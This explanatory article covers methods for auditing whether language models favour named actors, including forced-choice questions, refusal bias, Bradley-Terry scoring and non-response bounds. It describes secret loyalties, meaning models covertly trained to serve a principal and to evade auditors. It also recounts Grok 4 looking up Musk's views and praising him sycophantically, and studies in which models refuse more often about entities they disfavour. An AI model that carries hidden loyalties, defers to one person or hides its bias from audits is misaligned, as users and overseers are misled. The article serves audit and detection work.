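# Forced-choice questions as a test of preference between named actors in language-model audits

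## How unequal refusals can look like a preference

In a language-model audit, an auditor systematically tests a model's behaviour by sending it many prompts and scoring the replies. Some audits check whether the model favours the interests of particular actors, which can be people, companies, countries or other organisations. For example, an audit might test whether the model judges one company more kindly than its competitor, or one country more harshly than its neighbour.

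Auditors usually test whether a model prefers one actor over another by asking about one actor at a time. A single-actor question might read: "Should a hospital buy its scheduling software from Company A? Answer yes or no, and explain." The auditor then does a name swap, sending the same prompt with Company B in place of Company A, and compares the two sets of answers. A forced-choice question names both companies in one prompt and offers no neutral answer: "A hospital must buy its scheduling software from Company A or Company B. Which should it choose? Reply with one name only."

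Under single-actor questioning, a model can answer about Company A and refuse about Company B, but if it refuses a forced-choice question, it refuses about both companies. A refusal is a reply without a substantive answer, such as "I can't assist with that request", though auditors define refusals differently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' dialects and stated profiles, also counts replies that ask for clarification when the task called for an answer, and calls them "soft refusals".

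### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 single-actor questions about A and the same 1,000 about B. The model answers 900 of the questions about A and 450 of those about B, and refuses the rest. In both cases 80% of its answers are favourable, so it answers favourably to 720 of the 1,000 questions about A (72%) and 360 of the 1,000 about B (36%). That gap looks like a strong preference for A, but it comes entirely from the model refusing more of the questions about B.

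The arithmetic is a product of two quantities. One is willingness to answer, the probability that the model gives a substantive answer. The other is the share of those answers that are favourable:

favourable share of all prompts = willingness to answer × favourable share of answers

The share of questions that get a favourable answer is the share answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are favourable. For A this is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and for B it is 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. The whole gap arises because the model answers questions about A twice as often. Combining the two rates can also hide a difference. If only 40% of the answers about A were favourable, A's total would be 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, the same as B's, and the auditor would report equal treatment even though answers about B were favourable twice as often as answers about A.

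Discarding the refusals and comparing 80% with 80% is safe only if the questions the model refused resemble the ones it answered. The model may have refused questions about B's lawsuits and answered ones about B's office locations, in which case the 80% overstates how favourably it treats B. The auditor cannot check this, because the missing answers do not exist, but can calculate the extremes. If none of the refused questions would have drawn a favourable answer, the favourable shares stay at 72% for A and 36% for B. If all of them would have, the shares rise to 82% and 91%. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere between 46 points in A's favour and 19 points in B's.

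*Framing the Narrative* (2026) applies this kind of bound to real data. The study estimates how far a liberal or conservative biography in the prompt moves a model's answers, and some models failed to respond more often under some biographies than others. For Claude Haiku 5.5, about 78% of the data remained when the analysis kept only the cases with a usable response under every biography being compared. Within those matched cases, the unequal non-response made no material difference to the estimated effect. When the analysis assigned the missing responses in the least favourable way, the effect could lie anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146, so even its direction was uncertain. Such bounds are deliberately pessimistic, but the responses can support little more without some assumption about the refusals.

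### Unequal refusals in a real audit

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, compared an audit's verdicts with refusals included and excluded. They gave three small open-weight models prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. Another asked what action to take in settings such as housing assistance.

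Of the three models, only Llama 3.1 8B refused any prompts, and it refused more often in North Korean cases than in American ones. On the prompts about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean cases and 20 of 60 American ones. On the prompts about actions, the counts were 58 and 33. Auditors commonly filter out refusals before scoring, which would remove all 154 of these replies and hide the disparity.

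Leaving the refusals in did not help much. Kashif and colleagues scored the full set with seven tools, which included word lists, classifiers and language models acting as judges. One word list, Bias-Lexicon, scored polite refusals as free of bias. Including them therefore lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores on the prompts about feelings from 2.16 to 1.95, which made the group that the model refused more often look better treated than it did without them. The ratio from another word list, HurtLex, moved the other way, but by accident, because its entry "can" matched the start of "can't" in every refusal.

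Counting each refusal as a reply without offensive content made North Koreans look less wronged than before. The error in the worked example ran in the opposite direction, because each refusal about B counted as a prompt without a favourable answer and made B look disfavoured. An auditor who includes refusals has to decide how to score them, and that decision can determine the direction of the result.

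Refusals are easy to miscount. A filter that recognised only straight apostrophes missed twenty of Llama's refusals, which used a curly one in "can't". This lowered the measured refusal ratio on the prompts about actions from 1.76 to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues propose reporting the refusal rate for each group separately from the bias in the answers that the model did give. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of name-swapped prompts about international conflicts, similarly reports its bias scores with and without the pairs that contain a refusal or a rejected premise. Separate reporting keeps the two measures from distorting each other, but it does not explain why the refusal rates differ. As Kashif and colleagues acknowledge, North Korean prompts may trigger caution about sanctions, which is different from hostility to North Koreans.

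Refusals can also reflect a preference, so it isn't safe to treat them as noise. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities to which a user might donate, then asked each model for donation advice about pairs of them. All five models refused more often when the pair included less-preferred entities, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A model that refuses half the questions about B may therefore be cautious about a topic associated with B, or it may disfavour B and show it by refusing. An auditor cannot tell which from the refusal rate alone.

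Forced choice is meant to measure preference separately from refusal. If the model in the worked example has no preference, it should pick A and B about equally often once the auditor has balanced the order of the names. If it favours A, it should keep picking A. This inference depends on some conditions, chiefly that requiring the model to choose does not itself create or reverse the preference.

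### Three things an auditor may want to know

Forced choice tests a model's relative preference between actors whom the auditor has already named. It does not directly test for bad behaviour that involves no rival actors, such as flattering the user or writing insecure code. An auditor with no list of suspects may also want to know whom, if anyone, the model serves, but forced choice cannot identify an actor who is missing from the prompt.

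Interest in whom a model serves has grown along with the worry that it could be serving someone secretly. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that somebody with access to a model's training could make it work covertly for them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of that paper, defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users or other people affected during regular operation. That actor, called the principal, could be a state, a corporation, an executive at an AI company, or anyone else identifiable with the means and motive to compromise a model.

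Each half of the definition excludes a different case. A company that publishes an instruction to promote its own products has given its model an overt loyalty, which customers and regulators can see and object to. A model that picks up bad goals by accident in training is misaligned, but no one chose a beneficiary. Kwon and colleagues think the existence of a specific principal helps defenders because it gives them something definite to look for. They call for evaluations that cover a prioritised set of possible principals, in situations where those principals' interests are at stake, with matched controls. Forced choice could help compare a suspected principal with similar actors.

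A loyalty's activation condition, the circumstances in which it shows itself, could be as narrow as a single password or so broad that the model looks for chances to act on it in every conversation. Researchers have trained models with narrow secret loyalties that auditors failed to detect when they saw only prompts and replies.

### The Grok 4 case

The best-known public example of a model deferring to one person is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Users noticed in the model's displayed reasoning that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" The Arizona Daily Star described another case, which the independent researcher Simon Willison reproduced. Grok 4 was asked to comment on the conflict in the Middle East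 and searched the social network X for what Musk had said about it, though the prompt did not mention him.

The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) described this habit as having no official instruction behind it. By 13 July xAI had written in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later xAI published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. According to xAI, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing that it was Grok 4 from xAI, searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt again to require answers based on independent analysis, not on the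 stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Before xAI commented, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had similarly suggested to the Arizona Daily Star that the model may have taken "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. On either account, Grok 4 does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty, because no one intended the behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the case only to illustrate what undisclosed deference to one actor can look like in a deployed system. The deference appeared in answers about Mars and Gaza, so an auditor who used only forced choices between Musk and other executives could have missed it.

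Four months later, users of X ran something closer to a forced-choice test by asking Grok to compare Musk with famous rivals, and Grok chose Musk. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok rated Musk fitter than LeBron James and would have picked him ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Other users tried the name swap, and VentureBeat reported that identical prompts about Bill Gates or other figures often drew far more critical answers. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the model. The evidence consists largely of posts that users found worth sharing, so it shows that Grok could produce such answers but gives little indication of how often it did.

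### What "preference" can mean for a model

Auditors can test for preferences without deciding whether a model experiences anything. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define preferences as stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, and they set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the chosen task. A reasonable working standard for an audit of actors is to count a choice as a genuine preference if it stays the same when the wording, order and setting change, and if it predicts other behaviour.

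The order of the options is the easiest of these to get wrong. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small Qwen model either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. In the cases that tested coherence, the prompt set a deadline that only the six-month payment could meet, yet the model chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Closer analysis showed that this apparent indecision came from choosing by the position of the options. An auditor who always listed Company A first could mistake such an order effect for loyalty to Company A. Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several of their models, and dealt with them by randomising the order and estimating the bias separately.

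*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models choose between countries on various traits, and varied both the phrasing of the question and the deployment context. Rewording produced a statistically significant shift in 10% of the comparisons, and changing the context did so in 37%. A preference between two countries that holds up under every paraphrase may therefore be specific to one deployment context rather than general to the model.

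Forced answers can also be consistent without revealing much about preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used expanded-choice questions, which add neutral answers such as "equal preference" or "depends", and found that models chose a neutral answer in 48% to 100% of cases when asked to state their preferences. A forced-choice format would have recorded a preference for one option in each of those cases.

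Models can pass the consistency tests, but their preferences may still not predict some of their other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking fitted to each of seven models' choices predicted new choices between countries with 93% accuracy on average, yet the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives. Slama and colleagues found that five models' preferences between entities predicted their donation advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The same models took a reading-comprehension test where correct answers would supposedly earn money for an entity. Two were less than one percentage point more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the reverse, and two showed no clear relationship. The preferences made no detectable difference to performance on complex multi-step tasks.

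## What a choice between two names can establish

Forced-choice questions come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how people perceive physical stimuli. Researchers faced a version of the auditor's problem, because people's answers depended on how readily they would say "yes" as well as on what they had seen or heard. The theory they developed can be used to work out which kinds of reluctance a choice between two names removes.

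### Origins in psychophysics

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* describes how to place things on a scale when no instrument can measure them. For example, a judge can look at two specimens of handwriting and say which is better. Thurstone assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies from one viewing to the next, and that the judge picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The two specimens lie close together on the scale if the judge picks each about half the time, and far apart if the judge picks the same one nearly every time.

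The law turns the proportion of choices into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens. x₁₂ is the proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. The two σs are how much each impression fluctuates, and r is how far they fluctuate together. In the simplest case, the impressions fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times x₁₂. A judge who picks specimen 1 in 76% of comparisons then places it one unit above specimen 2.

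Thurstone anticipated the case for forced choice in audits when he discussed r. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the mood has little effect on which one is judged better. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and the law exaggerates the distance between them. He expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting. Still, a prompt that puts two companies side by side could in principle produce a difference that separate questions about them would not.

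Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 book, separates what a person perceives from how readily they say "yes". In a yes-no hearing test, a person listens to a burst of noise and says whether it contained a tone. The number of "yes" answers depends on how well they can hear the tone and on their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before saying "yes".

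Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of an observer who says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 trials without one. From these counts, we can estimate that the evidence on the two kinds of trial differs by 1.17 standard deviations on average. If a more cautious observer had equally good hearing but set the criterion for saying "yes" one standard deviation higher, that change alone would lower the counts to about 25 with a signal and 5 without.

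In a two-alternative forced-choice test, each trial has two intervals, and the observer must say which one contains the tone. The two observers would both be right about 80% of the time, because each simply picks the interval with more evidence and neither needs a criterion for how much evidence is enough to say "yes". Landy notes that psychologists often describe such tests as "bias-free" for this reason, but that people often favour one of the intervals regardless of the tone. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* states that the result is free of the criterion only if an observer with no signal to go on would choose each interval equally often.

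In a hearing test, the listener does not know in advance which trials contain the tone and so has to apply the same criterion to all of them. In an audit, the prompt names the companies, and a language model may apply a stricter criterion to favourable statements about Company B than to those about Company A. Forced choice removes caution that applies equally to both companies, but not necessarily caution about one of them.

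### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model makes this difference precise. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each actor a score, u, and makes the choice between two actors depend only on the difference between their scores:

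log-odds of choosing A over B = u(A) − u(B)

The odds are the probability of choosing company A divided by the probability of choosing company B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a model picks A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. If it picks each company half the time, the log-odds are zero. Thurstone's law uses a normal curve instead of the logistic curve used in the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well.

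Because the difference between two actors' scores gives the log-odds of choosing one over the other, the odds multiply across pairs. If a model picks A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, it should pick A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. An auditor can test this by asking about A and C directly. If the result is clearly different, one score per actor does not describe the model's choices. A model might rank software companies by price in some prompts and by security in others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several underlying rankings predicted models' choices better than one did, using comparisons that ranged from city populations to jokes and moral dilemmas. When a model uses several rankings, u(A) − u(B) is an average over the auditor's particular mix of prompts.

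### Reluctance attached to the whole question

A model that receives a forced-choice question can still refuse it. The simplest way to represent this is to treat refusal as a third outcome with its own score, r:

probability of A = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^r)

probability of B = e^u(B) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^r)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominator, and r with it, so the odds of A against B are the same however often the model refuses. Suppose a model picks A in 60% of the questions it answers. If it refuses 10% of all questions, it picks A in 54% and B in 36%. If it refuses 70%, it picks A in 18% and B in 12%. The ratio of A to B is 3 to 2 in both cases.

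Statisticians use the same property to handle draws in chess. Glickman (2025) explains in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that, in a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, changing the probability of a draw does not change the ratio of wins to losses.

The cancellation depends on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the psychologist Duncan Luce argued for the axiom in simple decisions but expected complex decisions to depend on the stages in which they are made. If a model first decides whether to answer and only then picks a company, refusals reduce the shares of A and B by the same proportion, and the odds between them stay the same. If it first picks a company and then decides whether to name it, it may withhold B more often than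 A, which would change the odds.

### Reluctance attached to one name

Suppose that Company B is under sanctions and the model avoids recommending it. In a forced-choice question, it can avoid naming B by naming A. If w stands for a model's readiness to give a particular name as its answer, whatever the question, the log-odds become:

log-odds of choosing A over B = [u(A) − u(B)] + [w(A) − w(B)]

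The auditor observes only the total log-odds. A value of 1.39, or 80% for A, could come entirely from a preference for A, entirely from reluctance to name B, or from any mixture of the two.

In the previous section's example, the model answered questions about A twice as often as questions about B, but its answers were equally favourable to both. If the model is reluctant to discuss B as a topic, it may refuse some forced-choice questions, but its remaining answers should split evenly. If it is instead reluctant to give B's name as an answer, and this reluctance carries over in the same proportion, it will name A twice as often as B. A then gets 67% of the choices because of the same confound the forced-choice test was meant to remove.

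Models can also choose a name because it is popular. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) included multiple-choice questions for which "none of the above" was correct. Models chose that option 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. They were right far less often when they chose popular names than when they chose obscure ones, but about equally confident. If Company A is a household name and Company B is a small rival, some choices of A may reflect its popularity.

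### Asking which is worse

A partial remedy is to ask both "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" A readiness to name A makes A a more likely answer to both questions, whereas a preference for A makes it a more likely answer to "Which is better?" and a less likely answer to "Which is worse?" The derivation below uses the Bradley-Terry model and is not a published result. The closest published work is probably *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which asked language models both "Which city is larger?" and "Which city is smaller?" to see whether their answers agreed.

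Write P for the preference term, u(A) − u(B), and N for the naming term, w(A) − w(B). The log-odds that the model names A are then:

when asked which is better: P + N

when asked which is worse: −P + N

Half the difference between the two is P, and half their sum is N.

Suppose the model names A 80% of the time when asked which actor is better and 60% of the time when asked which is worse. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half the difference, 0.49, measures the preference for A and corresponds to choosing A 62% of the time. Half the sum, 0.90, measures the tendency to name A whichever question is asked. With that tendency and no preference, a model would name A 71% of the time. Most of the apparent 80% preference therefore comes from the tendency to name A.

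The raw percentages may make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the auditor asked each question 100 times and the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the preference alone would be about 54% to 69%.

The method assumes that the naming term is the same for both questions. If it is N₁ for "better" and N₂ for "worse", half the difference equals P + (N₁ − N₂)/2, so any difference between the naming terms biases the estimate of preference. A rule against criticising A would have this effect. For example, a model might be indifferent between the companies and name each as better half the time, but name A as worse only 5% of the time because it has learned not to criticise A. The log-odds are 0 and −2.94, so half the difference is 1.47, and the method would give an estimate that the model prefers A 81% of the time.

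The separate answers give some warning, because A has an advantage on only one of the questions, but they cannot establish the cause. To check whether the model has learned never to disparage living people, an auditor could compare A with another living person, since that rule should affect both names equally. A rule that protects only A would still give A an advantage in that comparison, but many auditors would count such a rule as favouritism.

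"Worse" also has to work as the exact opposite of "better", which it does not always do for people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an experiment in which people considered two holiday destinations, one with more good features and more bad features than the other. People tended to choose that destination both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The better/worse method would record this as readiness to name the destination, but more likely people looked for good features when asked which they would prefer and bad features when asked which they would cancel. The same paper found that reward models, which score language models' replies during training, also responded differently to positive and negative words depending on how the prompt was framed.

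### Cancelling order effects

The order of the options can affect a model's choice much more than the preference an auditor is looking for. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four language models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and in 53% for the least consistent.

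Glickman traces the usual way of modelling order effects to 1977 work by Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver. Applied to chess, this method adds a fixed amount to a player's log-odds of winning when they play white and subtracts the same amount when they play black. It can also describe a language model that favours the first name in a prompt. If P is the model's preference for A over B, in log-odds, and O is the order effect, the log-odds of choosing A are P + O when A comes first and P − O when B comes first, so the average of the two is P.

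Averaging percentages instead of log-odds gives a different answer when the order effect is strong. Suppose that without any order effect a model would choose A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, and that O is 3. The model then chooses A 98.2% of the time when A comes first and 11.9% of the time when B does. The average of these percentages is 55%, which looks close to indifference. The corresponding log-odds, 4 and −2, average to 1, which converts back to 73%.

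This compression towards 50% can also make two preferences look different when they are not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments on whether models favour their own text. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, it chose by position in 72% of the cases involving its own text, but in only 26% of those involving other models' text. Its own text therefore did about 20 percentage points worse than the others in the raw figures, but about 2 points better among the cases it decided the same way in both orders.

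An auditor needs to ask about every pair in both orders, because the size and direction of the order effect can vary. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that a model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in one political science study and hardly at all in another. Random variation explains little of this, because repeating identical requests produced the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Glickman proposes that in chess the advantage of playing white may grow with the strength of the players. If something similar holds for well-known companies, subtracting one average order effect from every pair would leave errors in most of them. Asking in both orders avoids this problem if the order effect is the same size whichever company comes first.

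An auditor can combine both corrections by asking four versions of each question:

| Prompt | Log-odds of naming A |
|---|---|
| Which is better, A or B? | P + N + O |
| Which is better, B or A? | P + N − O |
| Which is worse, A or B? | −P + N + O |
| Which is worse, B or A? | −P + N − O |

Adding the two "better" rows, subtracting the two "worse" rows and dividing by four leaves P. The order effect cancels even if it differs between "better" and "worse".

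Log-odds become infinite when a model names the same company every time, which often happens with language models. Psychologists have the same problem with observers who make no mistakes. Landy describes the usual correction, which is to add half a response to each count. A model that names A in 20 out of 20 replies is then treated as naming it in 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

### Refusals that remain

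Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 forced-choice questions. The model refuses 60 and picks A in 98 of the 140 it answers, which is 70%. These answers alone do not rule out indifference, even though 70% looks like a clear preference. Depending on what the model would have picked in the refused questions, its true share for A could be anything from 49% (98 out of 200) to 79% (158 out of 200).

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people do not respond. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to polls of two-candidate elections. The width of the interval always equals the share of missing responses, which is 30 percentage points in the audit example. Asking 20,000 questions instead of 200 would reduce the sampling error but not those 30 points.

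Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the middle of the interval if a single figure is needed and nothing is known about the missing answers. Here that is 64%, which can be wrong by at most 15 points, whereas the 70% can be wrong by up to 21. The bounds get very wide when refusals are common. One New York Times/Siena College poll that they discuss reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, and about 54% of those who chose between the two main candidates favoured Donald Trump. With no assumptions about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

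In the audit, the lower end of the interval requires an extreme pattern. For the model to be exactly indifferent, it would have to have picked B in 58 of the 60 refused questions. That would be a strange coincidence if its refusals were unrelated to its choices, but reluctance to name B would produce it. For instance, a model with a very slight preference for B might pick A in 98 questions and B in 102, but refuse 60 times when it is about to name B. The auditor would then see 98 answers for A and 42 for B, the same 70% share for A as in the example.

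The auditor can ignore refusals when the chance of refusing does not depend on which option the model would have picked. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes a survey in which students in Vienna chose between foreign universities, and 91 of the 303 students accidentally overlooked the question about Paris and Milan. If they overlooked it regardless of which city they preferred, the remaining answers are fewer but no less representative. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, developed a model for testing whether missing answers depend on the preference they would have shown, and found little evidence that they did in a survey about the qualities of a good teacher. A language model's refusals are less likely to be accidental, and Slama and colleagues' finding that models refused more often about less-preferred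 entities gives the auditor reason to be careful about ignoring them.

Sometimes the condition holds within each topic but not across all of them. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions concern office software, the other 100 concern defence contracts, and all 60 refusals are about defence. The model picks A in 60 of the 100 software questions and in 38 of the 40 defence questions it answers. If its refusals within defence do not depend on the choice, it would have picked A in about 95 of the 100 defence questions. The corrected share is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, which is higher than the auditor's original 70%. Weighting by topic does not help if the model refuses defence questions mainly when it is about to name B. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about polls, which routinely weight respondents by demographic group and so assume that, within each group, those who respond resemble those who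 do not.

### Choices have no zero point

Choices between A and B depend only on the difference between u(A) and u(B), so they can't show how high either score is, no matter how many are collected. Cattelan explains that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time, both companies' scores could be high or both could be low.

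A reader could easily mistake the relative scores in the Vienna survey for absolute ones. Cattelan reports scores of 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris and zero for Stockholm, and the other three universities also scored above zero. Stockholm's score is zero only because the analysis used it as the reference point. If London were the reference, every other university would have a negative score, but the predicted choices would be the same. The scores show that Stockholm was the least popular of the six, but the students may still have been happy to go there.

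A model that strongly prefers company A to company B may be loyal to A or hostile to B. Comparisons with other companies help to distinguish the two. If the model prefers A to B, C and D by similar margins and chooses evenly among those three, A is the unusual one. But the result is still relative to that group, and a model that favoured all four companies equally over everyone else would appear to have no preference. An auditor also cannot merge a study of companies with a separate study of countries unless at least one actor appears in both, as Cattelan points out for surveys about drinks.

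Finding a zero point requires a different question or another assumption. An auditor could ask whether a hospital should buy from A or buy nothing, and use "nothing" as the zero. But the model can then avoid endorsing A without naming a competitor, so caution about A affects the result much as it does in questions about a single actor.

The scale has no natural unit either. Thurstone measured distance relative to how much a judge's impressions fluctuated, and in a language model that fluctuation depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. When the answer is a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A model that picks A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 73% of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero. Auditors therefore need comparable settings to compare the strength of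 two models' preferences. A unanimous result at temperature zero may conceal a difference so small that the model would have chosen a neutral answer if it had one, as models often did in *Mind the Gap*.

### Preference and judgements of merit

In a hearing test, one interval contains the tone, so one answer is correct. A question about which company a hospital should choose may also have a better answer, and a model that picks A may have judged, correctly or not, that A's software is more reliable. The Bradley-Terry model does not separate this judgement from favouritism, because u(A) includes every reason for choosing A except those specific to saying its name.

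An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by writing two product descriptions and swapping the companies' names between them. If the model chooses the cheaper and more reliable product whichever company sells it, its choices follow the descriptions, but if it chooses A both times, they follow the name. The model may still have a legitimate reason for always choosing A, such as knowing something about A's record that the descriptions leave out. Inventing facts about real companies cannot fully remove that knowledge, and the auditor cannot switch to invented companies because the audit is meant to study the real ones.

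A model may choose A over B because somebody trained it to serve A or because it has read many good reviews of A. An auditor can learn more from a question where these two explanations predict different answers, such as one stating that A's product failed a safety test and B's passed. A model that relies on reviews then has a strong reason to switch to B. If the model still chooses A, A's perceived merit becomes a less plausible explanation, but the auditor has not yet shown that the model would act for A in any other way.

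## Experiments that measured preference and refusal in the same models

To find out whether a model that chooses one actor over another also favours that actor in other ways, researchers have to measure several behaviours in the same model. Slama and colleagues did this with five models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They compared the models' preferences between entities to which a user might donate with their donation advice, their refusals to give advice, and their performance on tasks where good work would benefit an entity.

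### How the study measured preference

The study compared 72 entities in all 2,556 possible pairs. Each model was asked which of two entities had the most positive impact on the world and was told to reply with only a name. Every pair was presented to each model five times, three in one order and two in the other, so an order effect would mostly but not completely cancel.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. In chess, where the system originated, players gain points when they win more games than their ratings predict and lose points when they win fewer. Ratings normally change after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. Slama and colleagues avoided this by starting every entity at 1500 and updating once, after all the comparisons in a round:

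rating = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

All entities start with the same rating, so each is expected to win half of its 71 comparisons in a round, or 35.5. An entity that won 50 would score 1500 + 32 × 14.5 = 1964. These ratings are a rescaled count of wins. They rank the entities, but a given gap in points does not correspond to fixed odds, unlike a gap in Bradley-Terry scores.

As a second measure, each model ranked 36 of the entities in a single list, from best for the world to least good. The researchers compared the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If d is the difference between an entity's positions in the two lists and n is the number of entities, then, without ties:

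ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 in all five models. At 0.92, an entity's two positions in a list of 36 typically differ by about four places.

A model could produce consistent rankings by following some arbitrary rule, so the researchers also had the models sort the same entities alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was almost unrelated to their preferences (0.06 to 0.09). This eliminates alphabetical order as an explanation for the rankings, but not other arbitrary rules, such as favouring famous names.

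In this study, "preference" means a judgement about which entity does more good. The study was not designed to determine whether a model ranked one entity above another because of evidence about their work or because of favouritism.

### Donation advice and refusals

In the advice experiment, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts did not instruct the models to act on their preferences.

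The donation question is close to the preference question, because a model that judges one charity to do the most good would normally recommend it to a donor. The high correlations show that the models' judgements carry over into advice, but they are weaker evidence that the models would promote those entities when nobody asked for a recommendation.

To measure reluctance, the researchers repeated each donation question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. They recorded 101 if it never gave one. A valid answer had to name exactly one of the two entities, so the count includes some hedged and garbled replies as well as refusals. All five models needed more attempts when the pair included less-preferred entities.

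Slama and colleagues then fitted a regression to see how the two entities in a pair combine:

attempts = b₀ + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + b₃L₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the two entities' preference ratings, rescaled so that 0 is average and −1 is one standard deviation below average. The last term, the interaction, allows the effect of one entity's rating to depend on the other's. For Model C, b₁ was −2.96, b₂ was −3.15 and b₃ was 2.80. A pair in which both entities are one standard deviation below average should need 2.96 + 3.15 + 2.80 = 8.91 more attempts than a pair of average entities.

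The table shows the same calculation for all five models. Its last three columns give the predicted change in attempts relative to a pair of average entities. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Model | Correlation between preference and ease of getting an answer | Both low | One low, one high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
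| B | 0.76 | +4.0 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| C | 0.83 | +8.9 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| D | 0.66 | +43.3 | −8.2 | −26.9 |
| E | 0.81 | +21.0 | −6.0 | −9.1 |

Models A and D have fairly similar rank correlations, but a pair of low-rated entities requires about one extra attempt in Model A and 43 in Model D. A rank correlation measures how consistently refusals follow preference, not how many refusals there are. In the regression, the two ratings explained between 5% and 31% of the variation in attempts, so most of it came from other factors.

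Model D's figures also depend heavily on questions it never answered, which made up 37% of its data. As a check, the researchers excluded unanswered questions and found that the other four models still refused more often when the subject was a less-preferred entity. They left Model D out of this check because it had too many missing answers.

The refusals are concentrated in pairs where the model rates both entities poorly. Forced choice may therefore work well when an auditor compares a favoured company with a disfavoured one, but badly when both are disfavoured.

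### Reasons the models gave

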